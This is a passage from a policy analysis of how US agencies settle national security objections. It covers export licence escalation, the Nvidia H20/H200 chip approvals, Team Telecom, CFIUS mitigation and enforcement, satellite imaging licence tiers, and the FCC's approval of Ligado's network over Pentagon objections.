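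The 90-day limit also excludes several kinds of waiting. The clock stops while the exporter answers questions or agrees to a delay, and it may stop while the exporter negotiates changes to avoid a denial. It also stops for official checks on the buyer, assurances from a foreign government, and consultations that international arrangements require. For some militarily useful exports to Iran, North Korea or Syria, the government must notify Congress 30 days before issuing a licence, and those days don't count either.

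The order limits some of these pauses. A check on the buyer stops the clock only if BIS requests it within five days of finding that it needs one; otherwise, the check has to fit within the ordinary time limits. After a timely check, BIS has five days to analyse the result. But a reviewing agency can ask for more information after it has received the first batch, and the clock stops again while the exporter responds. A case may therefore be 150 days old and still be on day 39 by the official count. If BIS returns an application because of defects that BIS couldn't correct, the exporter has to resubmit it and the count restarts from zero.

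The biggest weakness is that the rules on silence apply to the objectors but not to BIS. Defense loses its right to object if it says nothing for 30 days, and its right to appeal if it says nothing for five days after a decision. But if BIS says nothing for 90 days, the exporter gets no licence and has no obvious remedy. The procedure does not treat delay as approval, and the order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

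### How many disputes, and how long they take

Kim reports that agencies historically escalated only about 1% of applications to the Operating Committee. They appealed 5% to 10% of its decisions, and cases rarely went to the Review Board. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. At the historical rates, that would mean roughly 300 committee cases and 15 to 30 appeals.

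The real figures may well be higher. By October 2021, when Kim was writing, new rules on Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and military buyers had already sent the committee a "massive number" of cases, largely because the rules left unclear what officials should approve. The same thing happened after BIS updated its controls on advanced chips in October 2023. The resulting disputes overwhelmed the committee, BIS official Eileen Albanese said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024), adding that it was "never designed to handle a large quantity of cases in dispute".

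Escalation works best for an occasional hard case. When the policy itself is unclear, the same disagreement recurs with every application, and settling each one separately takes far more effort than clarifying the policy. Repeated disputes may be straining the process. BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* page states that the chair decides within 14 days "on average", but the regulation makes 14 days the limit. If the average is 14, some decisions are almost certainly late.

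Licensing as a whole has slowed. BIS took an average of 38 days per application in fiscal 2023, when it processed nearly 38,000 and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). BIS puts the average at 60 days for 2024 and 62 for 2025. It notes that both figures are well under 90 days and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025. But an average of finished cases excludes pending ones, so it can stay low while a backlog grows.

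Exporters describe much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed technology companies between January and March 2026 and published the results in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of the respondents, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit. The survey had only 31 substantive responses, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry, and CSIS found the companies through trade associations with an interest in faster licensing. This makes it poor evidence about the typical application, though it is better evidence about where difficult applications are delayed. Several companies said that applications for China seemed to be held at the final approval stage while BIS's leaders settled their policy.

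That kind of delay has little to do with the appeals. A department that uses every appeal can only move a case from day 39 to day 90, adding 51 days. The companies in the CSIS survey that sell mainly to China reported a median review of 210 days. Stopped clocks may account for some of this, but the escalation procedure does not cover an application that a senior official holds after the agencies have finished with it.

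Other accounts also suggest that the main bottleneck is at BIS. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 30% of surveyed companies believed that BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47% for other export control agencies, including those at Defense and Energy. In July, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released a letter to BIS that noted Commerce had lost roughly 20% of its staff and cited reports that routine applications were waiting indefinitely despite the 90-day limit.

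### Does the procedure favour Commerce or the objectors?

Some members of Congress believe that Commerce has too much power. In December 2023 Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review concluding that BIS had allowed a virtually unrestricted flow of American technology to companies controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, according to the committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023). In the review, McCaul also called for majority votes to replace BIS's final say and criticised the five-day window for appeals, according to AJOT's *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs*.

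In March 2024, the House passed a version of this idea, *H.R. 6602*, which would have required the Operating Committee to vote on cases involving countries under a comprehensive American arms embargo, as well as on the technologies for which a vote is now optional. The bill did not become law. Legilist's *Export Dispute Resolution Act* describes a later bill with the same aim, under which the chair would decide only when the committee could not reach a majority.

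Commerce has long been under suspicion. GAO's 1980s report *Export Controls* examined 671 applications that Commerce had referred to Defense in the first 12 days of April 1985. Commerce approved about 65% of the 60 applications that Defense wanted to deny. However, Defense had usually relied on general categories of concern instead of specific information about the sale, and it had not shown Commerce all the information it had. The 1995 order partly addressed this problem by requiring reasons and a legal basis for a denial.

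Kim defended the chair's power, writing that the vast majority of the chair's decisions in recent years had followed unanimous recommendations. Cases reach the committee only when agencies disagree, so this suggests that they often come to agree after discussion. She argued that where the chair had departed from Defense's recommendation, the facts or the regulations had not supported a denial. In her view, an agency that dislikes the policy should get it changed rather than ask the chair to ignore it in one case.

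Kim was defending her own record, and outsiders can't check her account because the committee's discussions are confidential. The low rate of appeals is consistent with her account, but appeals would also be rare if Defense officials often disagreed with the chair but seldom thought a case worth a senior official's time.

Majority voting would probably change less than its supporters expect. Defense would still need two allies, so it wouldn't gain a veto, and under the later bill the chair would still decide tied cases. The chair would lose power only when Defense, State and Energy all disagreed with Commerce, and those three can already overturn the decision at the Advisory Committee. The reform would mainly save them from having to appeal, which matters when there are hundreds of cases and five days to respond to each.

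GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) provides stronger evidence that Commerce can undo what the agencies have agreed. Defense officials identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had approved. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, explaining that some repeated assurances the exporter had already given and others concerned items or uses outside the application. Defense found out only when its staff looked up old licences as precedents. Even if every condition was redundant, Defense couldn't appeal changes it didn't know about. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the agencies before removing conditions.

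The opposite criticism is that security agencies can delay a sale just by objecting. A single recommendation to deny can send a case to the Operating Committee, even if the agency doesn't want the licence denied. Officials told GAO that their agencies had sometimes recommended denial because a formal dispute would get them more information. BIS keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few Defense and Energy staff can open, and Energy officials didn't always know a report existed. The agencies admitted that using disputes this way could waste resources and slow the process.

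The order limits delay by requiring a legal basis for each objection and a senior signature for each appeal. Neither requirement stops an agency from making a tactical objection at the first stage, where it needs only a plausible reason. But the officials who spoke to GAO wanted information, not delay, and BIS could remove much of the motive for such objections by sending the complete file with the referral. Punishing agencies for objections they later drop would be a mistake, because it would discourage them from changing their minds when they see new evidence.

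### When the president decides first: Nvidia's H20 and H200

A dispute is supposed to reach the president only after officials at every lower level have failed to settle it, but President Trump stepped in before then over two of Nvidia's AI chips.

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with performance low enough to avoid the licence requirement then in force. In April 2025 the government told the company that it would need licences. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant them. In August Trump confirmed that the company would give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. BIS includes the April restriction in its list of achievements for 2025, but not the reversal.

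The objections that became public came from Congress and former officials, not from the Pentagon through the Operating Committee. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to oppose the sales. So did a group of former officials and experts, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The payment also raised a legal problem, because export control law bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia sold few H20s under the arrangement, partly because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying them.

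On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the government. The same day, federal prosecutors in Texas announced a case against a network they accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China. Later that month Reuters reported that Commerce had sent H200 applications to State, Energy and Defense for the usual 30-day review.

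In January 2026 BIS changed its rule for such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions included testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap on shipments to China of half the volume sold to American customers. In early February the Financial Times reported that the State Department was pressing for tougher restrictions. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had approved small quantities, but that the company had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

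Executive Order 12981 does not stop a president from deciding before the agencies review licence applications. The H200 decision followed Kim's advice in one respect, since BIS changed the general policy instead of making an exception to it. But the sequence weakened the agencies' review. Trump had publicly announced the outcome before they received the applications, so an official who recommended denial would have been contradicting the president. That left the agencies to argue mainly about conditions, as the State Department reportedly did.

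## Settling an objection with conditions

A security agency that objects to a release is often worried about a specific risk, which conditions on the release can address. For instance, the Pentagon might accept a foreign-owned phone company if the owner's staff abroad could not read American call records.

Turning an objection into a conditional approval takes five steps. The objector names the harm. The agencies then choose a condition that makes the harm less likely, decide who will check compliance, set a penalty for breaking the condition, and agree when it ends. The phone company might have to keep its call records in the United States and let only approved employees open them. The Justice Department could inspect the access logs, and the company could lose its licence if it broke these conditions. The conditions could end if the foreign owner sold its stake.

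*Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, has a good rule for objections to satellite imaging licences. If the Department of Defense wants to restrict a system, it must describe in writing the specific interest at risk and explain why the system would harm it. It must then either list the conditions it needs or explain in detail why only a denial would be enough. This helps because agencies can't negotiate conditions until the objecting agency has identified the harm it wants to prevent.

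### Team Telecom: security agencies propose, the FCC decides

When a company with foreign owners applies to the FCC for a telecoms licence, the FCC may ask the Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security whether the application poses a security risk. Officials had long called these departments Team Telecom (FCC, 2020). In April 2020, President Trump's *Executive Order 13913* (White House, 2020) made them a formal committee with deadlines, chaired by the Attorney General.

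The committee starts by sending the company questions. Once the chair decides that the answers are complete, the committee has 120 days for an initial review. The Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to supply a written threat assessment. The committee may end the review by raising no objection or by recommending that the FCC attach standard conditions, which the agencies have agreed on in advance. If the standard conditions wouldn't be enough, the committee has another 90 days to decide whether to recommend a denial or propose terms for that company.

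A recommendation to deny, or to impose non-standard terms, also goes to a wider group of advisers that includes the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce. The advisers have 21 days to oppose it. If talks fail, the committee's members decide by majority vote, without the advisers. The departments with the most interest in attracting investment can therefore slow a harsh recommendation but can't block it. After such a vote, the chair must notify the president at least 15 days before the FCC receives the recommendation, which gives the president time to intervene.

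NTIA passes the recommendation to the FCC, which makes the final decision. The committee may show the FCC classified evidence without the company present. The committee's conditions bind the company only if the FCC writes them into the licence.

The deadlines are flexible. The 120 days begin only when the chair says so, and the committee can extend its review if the company fails to answer later questions. The Justice Department acknowledges that disagreements add time. For example, talks with the advisers can take 30 days, and the notices to the president and the FCC can take about another month. Bressie (2020), writing for a telecoms law firm, called the loopholes in the deadlines significant and warned that companies now ran a greater risk of losing licences they already held.

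That risk arises because the committee can vote to review any existing licence for new dangers, even if the company has kept all its promises. It can then recommend new conditions or revocation. Within a week of the order, executive branch agencies asked the FCC to revoke the licences of China Telecom's American subsidiary, partly because the subsidiary had broken assurances it gave the government in 2007. The FCC revoked them in October 2021.

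### CFIUS: the objectors sit on the committee

CFIUS, the foreign investment committee, has nine permanent members, including Defense and Homeland Security as well as Treasury and Commerce. After accepting the companies' notice, it has 45 days to review a deal and, if it needs more time, another 45 to investigate, which it can extend by 15 in extraordinary circumstances. If CFIUS can't resolve the risk, it may refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. On paper, the process takes at most 120 days.

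Bargaining over conditions often takes longer. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, companies withdrew 61 of the notices they filed that year, 58 of them after the investigation had begun. In 51 cases they filed again, which restarted the review period. Most had learned that CFIUS saw a risk and wanted more time to consider its terms. Withdrawal is formally voluntary, but if a company refuses, its deal may go to the president with the objection unresolved. In seven cases the companies abandoned their deals because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they would not accept the ones it proposed.

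CFIUS cleared 15 deals under mitigation agreements in 2025, about 7% of that year's notices. The share was about 8% in 2024, 15% in 2023 and 14% in 2022, according to the law firm Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026). Dechert notes that the decline began before the current administration, whose investment policy discourages open-ended agreements.

According to GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), the law requires CFIUS to base these agreements on a risk analysis and to consider whether officials can verify and monitor the terms over the long term. The Treasury assigns at least one other agency to join it in monitoring each new agreement.

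GAO read 19 agreements, too few to represent the rest. Of these, 17 required the company to hire people with particular qualifications, 16 let officials inspect the company, 11 required written policies, and eight required an outside auditor or monitor. One gave the company 14 days to nominate a security officer, who had to be a U.S. citizen living in the United States and eligible for a Secret clearance. The company pays the outside auditor or monitor, which creates a conflict of interest. The agencies can reject the company's candidates, and some recent agreements include rules to deal with the conflict.

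The difficulty of policing an agreement depends largely on the harm it is meant to prevent. If the Pentagon fears that a new owner will stop making a component, officials mainly have to confirm that the company still makes it. If they fear that the owner will see sensitive data, they have to check networks, staff permissions and access logs. Defense officials told GAO that agreements about data usually take more work, even though a supply agreement may protect something more important.

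### Nippon Steel: a committee that could not agree

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel offered nearly $15 billion for U.S. Steel. Security concerns became mixed with presidential politics because U.S. Steel is based in Pennsylvania, a swing state (Fortune, 2025). One of CFIUS's concerns was that Nippon might cut American steel production. That concern was specific enough for conditions to address, and Nippon offered several, but the committee's members could not agree whether the deal should go ahead.

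In December 2024, the agencies on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States sent President Biden a split recommendation on Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, and he blocked the purchase on 3 January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review that April. On 13 June he issued an order allowing the purchase if the companies signed a national security agreement with the Treasury, and the companies completed the purchase five days later, according to Hunton's *Nippon Steel Completes Acquisition of US Steel Under National Security Agreement*.

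Under the agreement, Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028, according to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025). The government also received a "golden share", a single share with special powers. These include appointing an independent director and a say over closing plants, moving the headquarters and changing the company's name, according to S&P Global (2025), which drew on securities filings. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the company would also need the president's approval to reduce or delay $14 billion of planned investment. Fortune (2025) separately reported that this was more than the companies had disclosed, and that Pennsylvania lawmakers attributed the difference to a new steel mill. Anyone checking whether Nippon had kept its promise would need to know which figure applied.

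The most visible changes between January and June were a new president and stronger terms. After its members had failed to agree for months, CFIUS left Biden 15 days to decide, with no agreed set of conditions to fall back on. A committee that cannot agree should at least send the president the best conditions its members could devise, with each member's reasons for thinking them adequate or not.

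Under most mitigation agreements, the government penalises a company after a breach, whereas the golden share lets the president block certain decisions in advance. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Lutnick reportedly warned that the president would use his veto, which suggests that the condition is effective. But a president can just as easily use this power to protect jobs in a particular town, whether or not the plant matters to national defence.

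### Satellite images and what foreign competitors already sell

American companies need a licence from the Secretary of Commerce to operate imaging satellites. For years the main argument was over resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Until 2014 companies generally could not sell images sharper than 50 centimetres to ordinary customers. That June, Commerce agreed to let DigitalGlobe, then the leading American seller, sell images as sharp as 25 centimetres, with each pixel covering a quarter of the area. The company could not sell the sharpest images until six months after its next satellite began operating.

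The 2014 decision relaxed the limit without settling when the government should impose one. In 2020 Commerce adopted a general test based on foreign availability, meaning whether customers can already get similar images elsewhere. Commerce consults Defense and State, then puts each system into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Who already offers similar images | What the government can require |
|---|---|---|
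| 1 | Sources outside the American licensing system, such as foreign companies | Basic conditions only |
| 2 | Only companies with American licences | Basic conditions, plus temporary limits on imaging in a crisis |
| 3 | Nobody | Everything in tier 2, plus temporary conditions written for that system |

The test is meant to show whether a restriction would achieve anything. If a foreign company sells similar pictures, restricting an American one mostly moves the sale abroad. If only American companies sell them, the government can restrict every seller at once. But the test leaves out how much damage the pictures could do, so a dangerous product can go into tier 1 because a foreign company also sells it. The result also depends heavily on what counts as similar. Under the rule, two sets of images are similar if customers would treat one as a substitute for the other, taking into account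 resolution, how often the satellite passes, and any restrictions a foreign government imposes.

The Pentagon had wanted tighter limits. It was mainly worried about radar satellites, which can track targets on the ground, and cameras that photograph other objects in space, according to Breaking Defense (2020). An earlier draft of the rule would have limited radar images to a resolution of 25 centimetres and banned companies from transmitting radar data outside the United States. The final rule included neither as a standard condition. SpaceNews reported that it also cut the time for reviewing a licence from 120 days to 60.

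Defense still has considerable power over tier 3 systems. It has 21 days to tell Commerce which temporary conditions it needs and for how long. Commerce then considers six points, including whether the risk is "specific and compelling", whether the condition would work, and whether something less restrictive would do. This test makes Defense explain itself, but Commerce must accept Defense's determinations on those points as final unless Commerce takes the dispute to more senior officials.

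The escalation procedure also favours the objector. There are three levels of committee, each with a chair from Commerce or its agency NOAA, as in export licensing. But unlike the chair of an export committee, the chair of an imagery committee can't overrule Defense, because the chair's draft licence must include the conditions that Defense or State considers necessary. If Commerce thinks these conditions go too far, its secretary or deputy secretary has to raise them with the other department and then, if necessary, with the National Security Advisor, who can refer the dispute to the president.

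Applicants have better protection against delay than exporters do. If Commerce misses the 60-day deadline, an applicant can ask for its licence. Commerce must then grant it within three days unless the applicant agrees to wait longer or Commerce has specific, credible evidence that the applicant won't follow the rules.

Under a separate emergency power, the Secretary of Defense or State can decide that companies in tiers 2 and 3 must temporarily stop collecting or distributing certain images. Neither secretary can delegate this decision, and the limits should cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary. Officials must also consider alternatives to a ban, such as delaying or blurring images. Commerce has to impose the limits immediately, even if it disagrees, and the White House should try to resolve any dispute within seven working days. Imposing the limits before resolving the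 dispute makes sense for troop movements, because a week's delay could make the restriction useless.

The government can sometimes restrict access to a technology without issuing an order. In October 2001 the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to images of Afghanistan from the commercial satellite Ikonos. Because the government had to pay for the restriction, it had a reason to keep it short.

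### Who drafts, checks and reopens the conditions

| | Foreign-owned telecoms | Foreign investment | Satellite imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the condition | Defense, Justice or Homeland Security; the FCC decides whether to impose it | CFIUS members, in negotiation with the companies | Defense or State says what it needs; Commerce writes it into the licence |
| Who checks it | The same security agencies | The Treasury and at least one other agency, sometimes with outside auditors | Commerce, through inspections and yearly certificates from the company |
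| Who can reopen the approval | The security agencies can review any licence, but only the FCC can change or revoke it | CFIUS, after a material misstatement or breach | Commerce, if the company asks for a change or breaks the rules |

An agency that drafts a condition but doesn't have to check compliance may ask for something impractical. CFIUS partly avoids this because its monitoring agencies also help negotiate the terms. In imagery licensing, Defense can specify a limit that Commerce has to enforce, so Commerce should ask, before issuing the licence, how an inspector would detect a breach.

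The power to reopen an approval involves a harder trade-off. A security agency may accept a release more readily if it can revisit the decision when the threat changes, but a company will invest less in a network it could lose without doing anything wrong. CFIUS offers companies a "safe harbor", which generally rules out a second review if they told the truth and keep to the agreement. The 2020 rule gives imagery companies similar protection by barring the government from adding conditions to an existing licence, apart from changes the company requests and enforcement action. A system can move to a less restrictive tier as foreign competitors catch up, but Commerce can't move it to a stricter one unless the company asks for a change that requires it. The emergency power makes this protection easier for Defense to accept.

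### Do the conditions hold?

Nobody knows how often companies break their conditions. Treasury officials told GAO that most violations of CFIUS agreements were minor, such as missed reporting deadlines, but that violations were hard to count, partly because agencies kept records differently. The number of fines is a poor measure of compliance, because a year with few fines may mean that companies behaved well or that officials weren't checking.

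Good evidence indicates that officials monitor agreements less often than they think they should. Treasury officials believed site visits should generally take place at least once a year, but many agreements got one about every three years. Defense wanted each case officer to handle no more than 15 agreements, but each handled about 27. The Department of Energy sometimes declined to lead monitoring in its own areas of expertise because it lacked the resources.

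The problem may have grown since. CFIUS agencies made 79 site visits in 2024, when they were monitoring 242 agreements and conditions, according to Mondaq. In 2025 they were monitoring 234 and made 40 visits, or about one for every six. Some agreements need no visits, and the law firm Pillsbury attributes the lower mitigation figures for 2025 partly to lapses in government funding. Even so, an agency that has not visited a company for years depends heavily on reports from the company and from auditors the company pays.

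CFIUS fines became more common and then apparently stopped. CFIUS issued only two in its first 48 years or so, for $1 million in 2018 and $750,000 in 2019. It issued four in 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Points from the 2023 CFIUS Annual Report*, and Mondaq reports five in 2024. The largest was $60 million against T-Mobile, which failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and did not report some incidents promptly. The law firms A&O Shearman and Fenwick found no sign of fines in 2025, although officials had identified violations.

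CFIUS may have trouble penalizing a company that breaks the terms of a deal, because every member has to agree to a fine. The committee has a strict timetable for approving deals, but GAO found that it had no deadlines for each step of enforcement and no written process for resolving disagreements about it. Officials said this had delayed action. The Treasury had drafted procedures by April 2025, but GAO still listed its recommendation as open in January 2026. The size of the maximum penalty is unlikely to be the problem. It was already $250,000 per violation or the value of the deal, whichever was greater, when the Treasury proposed raising it in 2024, according to Gibson Dunn's *Proposed Regulations and Recent GAO Report Signal Increased CFIUS Enforcement*. The final rule raised the fixed figure to $5 million.

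Vague duties also make enforcement harder. Homeland Security officials told GAO that older agreements used broad, simple language that companies could easily satisfy, while newer ones are more specific. An inspector can compare a list of authorised employees with a database's access logs, but has little to measure in a promise to "protect sensitive data". Defense officials cautioned, however, that a complex agreement is not necessarily more enforceable or effective. Each extra duty also gives an overstretched case officer something else to check.

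Conditions that never expire add to the work of monitoring. CFIUS agreements generally have no end date, and the number in force rose from about five in 2000 to almost 230 in 2022. The administration's February 2025 investment policy called for "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time", according to A&O Shearman. Yet CFIUS ended only 23 agreements in 2025, two fewer than in 2024. Its members have agreed to consider each agreement for termination every two years, which should help if they have time for the reviews.

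Under the imagery rule, a temporary condition expires automatically within a year after the government first gets suitable data from the system, unless Defense or State asks for an extension and shows why the condition is still necessary. After two one-year extensions, only the department's secretary can ask for more. In August 2023, about three years after the rule took effect, NOAA announced that it had lifted 39 temporary conditions.

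A fixed end date suits limits on a satellite's resolution, because foreign competitors eventually match it. But a foreign owner's access to private data may be as worrying in the tenth year as in the first. An agreement about that access should end when a specified event occurs, such as the owner selling its stake, and the monitoring agency needs enough staff to keep monitoring until then.

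## Approving over an objection: the Ligado case

Conditions settle an objection only if the people who must carry them out are willing and able. When the FCC approved Ligado's ground network in April 2020, several of the conditions it set depended on help from the Pentagon, which had already said they would not work. Ligado has still not built the network. It filed for bankruptcy in 2025 and is suing the government for $50 billion.

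### Ground transmitters beside GPS

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground. For years the frequencies just below GPS carried signals from other satellites, which were also faint, so makers of GPS receivers had little reason to filter them out.

Ligado's predecessor received a licence for satellite service in the L-band in 1989, as Judge Taranto recounted in *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States* (2026). In 2004 the FCC let it add ground transmitters. These can be a few streets away from a GPS receiver, so their signal can be much stronger there than one from a satellite. Going by the figures in the National Academies' *Analysis of Potential Interference Issues Related to FCC Order 20-48* (2023), a receiver ten metres from one of the base stations that the FCC eventually approved would pick up Ligado's signal at more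 than 100 billion times the strength of GPS.

Ligado and GPS use different frequencies, so a good filter in a GPS receiver can remove nearly all of Ligado's signal. But no filter cuts off at an exact frequency, and some receivers have weak filters. The National Academies thought the small amount of power Ligado could leak into GPS's own band was unlikely to do harm. As with aircraft altimeters, the problem is receivers that pick up strong signals from outside their band.

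The company's first attempt at a ground network failed. NTIA's *Petition for Reconsideration or Clarification of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2020) describes how in January 2011 the FCC gave the company, then called LightSquared, permission to go ahead on the condition that a working group first resolve the danger to GPS. In February 2012 NTIA concluded that there was no practical way to do so, and the FCC proposed to withdraw the permission. Congress had by then barred the FCC from spending money to lift the condition until it resolved the concerns. LightSquared went bankrupt that May and later returned under the name Ligado.

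Ligado applied again at the end of 2015, after reaching agreements with several makers of GPS equipment. It gave up ground use of the frequencies closest to GPS. In May 2018 it also offered to cap its main base stations at 10 watts, the level that Ligado (2018) said aviation officials had found acceptable.

### Two tests of harm

A GPS receiver measures the ratio of the satellite signal's strength to the background noise. Under the test that NTIA and the Pentagon supported, interference becomes unacceptable when this ratio falls by 1 decibel, a factor of about 1.26. A new transmitter therefore fails the test if it increases the background noise by roughly a quarter.

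Ligado wanted the FCC to consider whether a receiver performed worse, for example by reporting the wrong position. Suppose a car's navigation unit keeps working until its signal-to-noise ratio has fallen by 10 decibels, and a new base station lowers it by one. The base station would fail the 1 decibel test because it uses up some of the unit's safety margin, but it would pass the performance test because the unit still shows the car on the right street.

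The margin is worth protecting because a driver may need it between tall buildings, where the satellite signal is weaker, and because the next transmitter may reduce it by another decibel. Engineers can also apply the 1 decibel test before any harm occurs. Performance measures "only reveal problems after harmful interference has already occurred", according to a defender of GPS quoted in Inside GNSS.

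The main argument against the test was that FCC rules define harmful interference to a navigation service as interference that endangers its functioning, and a receiver that has lost 1 decibel usually works normally. NTIA replied that the test was meant to prevent harm, not to measure it. Critics also noted that the ratio can move by 2 or 3 decibels when no new transmitter is on. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a receiver can average out such variations in less than a minute and then detect a lasting change of under 1 decibel.

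The National Academies compared the three main sets of public tests:

| Tester | Who commissioned it | Receivers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | The department itself | 80 | Receivers differed by 60 decibels or more (a factor of a million) in how much of Ligado's power they could take before losing 1 decibel |
| A federal test network | Ligado | 14 | In a few cases, high-precision receivers suffered |
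| Roberson and Associates, a consulting firm | Ligado | 27 | One general navigation receiver and seven of 11 high-precision receivers had trouble |

For ordinary receivers, the result depended largely on the test. NTIA's engineers calculated that in a dense urban network of 10-watt base stations, 13% of general navigation receivers would lose at least 1 decibel. Roberson instead looked for position errors and found a problem with only one unit.

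High-precision receivers, which surveyors and farmers use to fix a position to within a centimetre or so, did badly on both tests. NTIA expected 64% of them to lose at least 1 decibel, and Roberson's tests found problems in about the same share, seven out of 11, although the two teams assumed different conditions. Edward Drocella, the head of NTIA's spectrum engineering division, declared that the separation distances for general and high-precision receivers would not change much if the limit were 3 or 5 decibels, so Ligado's opponents didn't need the strictest test to show that these receivers had a problem. The remedy remained in dispute. Better antennas fixed three of the seven receivers in Roberson's tests, but the other four could not take a new antenna.

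Testing can show which GPS receivers need filters, but part of the disagreement was over who should pay for them, which testing can't settle. Ligado's *The Facts* (2020) described the issue as whether GPS is entitled to protection outside its own band. If it is, a newcomer has to limit its transmissions enough for badly filtered receivers to keep working; otherwise, the owners of those receivers need better ones. NTIA complained that the FCC had in effect regulated every GPS receiver in the country without giving users proper notice.

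### From the objection to the vote

Two weeks before NTIA wrote to the FCC on 6 December 2019, the Transportation Department told NTIA in a letter that a base station at the proposed power would leave about 350,000 uncertified navigation devices in aircraft unprotected from interference. The department wanted the FCC to quantify the economic costs and weigh them against the network's benefits.

The military's case reached the public record much later. The Air Force had tested receivers at White Sands Missile Range in April 2016 but classified the results. In a February 2020 memo, it wrote that almost every GPS receiver in the armed forces could be affected. The Department of Defense (2020) reported that it had about a million of them, many inside weapons and aircraft. It expected to spend about $3.5 billion on modern replacements and to continue the work until at least 2035. It warned that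 changing the receivers to cope with Ligado's signals would cost billions more and take far longer.

In March the Pentagon asked NTIA to put this memo on the FCC's record, and NTIA did so in April, shortly before the vote. The memo listed the missions at risk and explained why replacing receivers would be slow. It did not include the test results behind the Pentagon's conclusion, so the public record lacked them.

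The FCC announced its 5–0 decision on 20 April. In two footnotes, it set aside the defence secretaries' letters because they discussed no technical analysis and because the secretaries' statutory duty over GPS did not override the FCC's authority. NTIA countered that the FCC had publicised supportive statements from other cabinet members. Mike Pompeo, the Secretary of State, and William Barr, the Attorney General, had both backed Ligado's plan as a way to speed up 5G. NTIA formally spoke for the whole executive branch, but cabinet members openly disagreed about the plan.

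Two commissioners thought the decision was a close call. According to Aviation Week's *Ligado Networks’ Drive To 5G Threatens GPS After FCC Ruling*, they felt "compelled to support the expert technical analysis" of the FCC's engineers but said the process had exposed "a fault line in spectrum decision-making".

The FCC attached these conditions:

- Base stations could transmit at no more than about 10 watts, over 99% less than in Ligado's 2015 application, and had to be at least 433 metres apart.
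- Ligado had to leave a 23-megahertz gap between its base stations' frequencies and the GPS band.
- It had to give notice before switching on base stations, monitor them, and be able to turn them off quickly if they caused trouble.
- It had to work with any agency that expected its GPS devices to suffer, and repair or replace the government receivers affected.

Ligado could meet the limits on power and frequency on its own, and an inspector could check that it had. Opponents already knew about both limits. Inside GNSS's *Opposition to Ligado Plan Remains Strong During Wait for Final Order* pointed out that Ligado had proposed them several years earlier and that government testing had taken them into account. However, Ligado needed others' help to fulfill its duty to repair or replace receivers.

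### Conditions that needed the objector's help

Before Ligado could repair military receivers, the Pentagon would have to work out which of its million receivers were vulnerable and tell the company about them, even though the locations and weaknesses of some were secret. The Pentagon would also have to take weapons out of service and retest each one with its new part. And a soldier whose GPS failed might not know whether Ligado had caused it.

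In its petition of 22 May 2020, NTIA called this condition "impractical, infeasible, and potentially illegal". Federal agencies generally can't add to their budgets by accepting money or goods from private companies. The FCC had relied on earlier opinions that allowed agencies to accept repairs from people who had damaged their property. NTIA objected that the Pentagon's receivers were in perfect working order and that Ligado would make them unreliable without damaging them. It also argued that the FCC had no authority to order another agency to identify its devices or negotiate with Ligado.

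NTIA proposed that, if the FCC would not rescind the approval, no base station in the main downlink band could start operating until NTIA and every affected agency had certified that it would not harm their GPS. Ligado would have to resolve agencies' complaints within 30 minutes, and for ten years it could not ask for any change to the conditions without the agencies' agreement. The certification requirement would have let NTIA or any affected agency block a base station, although their objections were legally only advice.

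NTIA's better suggestion was an independent test using Ligado's actual network settings. The FCC had commissioned similar work twice before, hiring the Mitre Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, to examine disputed interference when Congress told it to get outside advice. The test would probably have been more useful before the vote, because afterwards Ligado had an approval to defend.

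In January 2021 the FCC refused to suspend the approval while it considered the petition. It appears never to have ruled on the petition itself. The approval remains legally in force, but Ligado's potential lenders and customers have had to allow for the chance that the FCC will reverse it.

### Congress and the National Academies

The Pentagon's allies in Congress acted through the defence authorisation act for 2021, which became law on 1 January, three weeks before a new administration took office. The act barred the Pentagon from contracting with a company that ran a ground network in these frequencies unless the defence secretary certified that the network did not interfere with military GPS. It also stopped the Pentagon from spending money to comply with the FCC's order until the secretary had sent Congress a cost estimate. The act therefore restricted the Pentagon's cooperation, which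 the FCC had made a condition of Ligado's launch.

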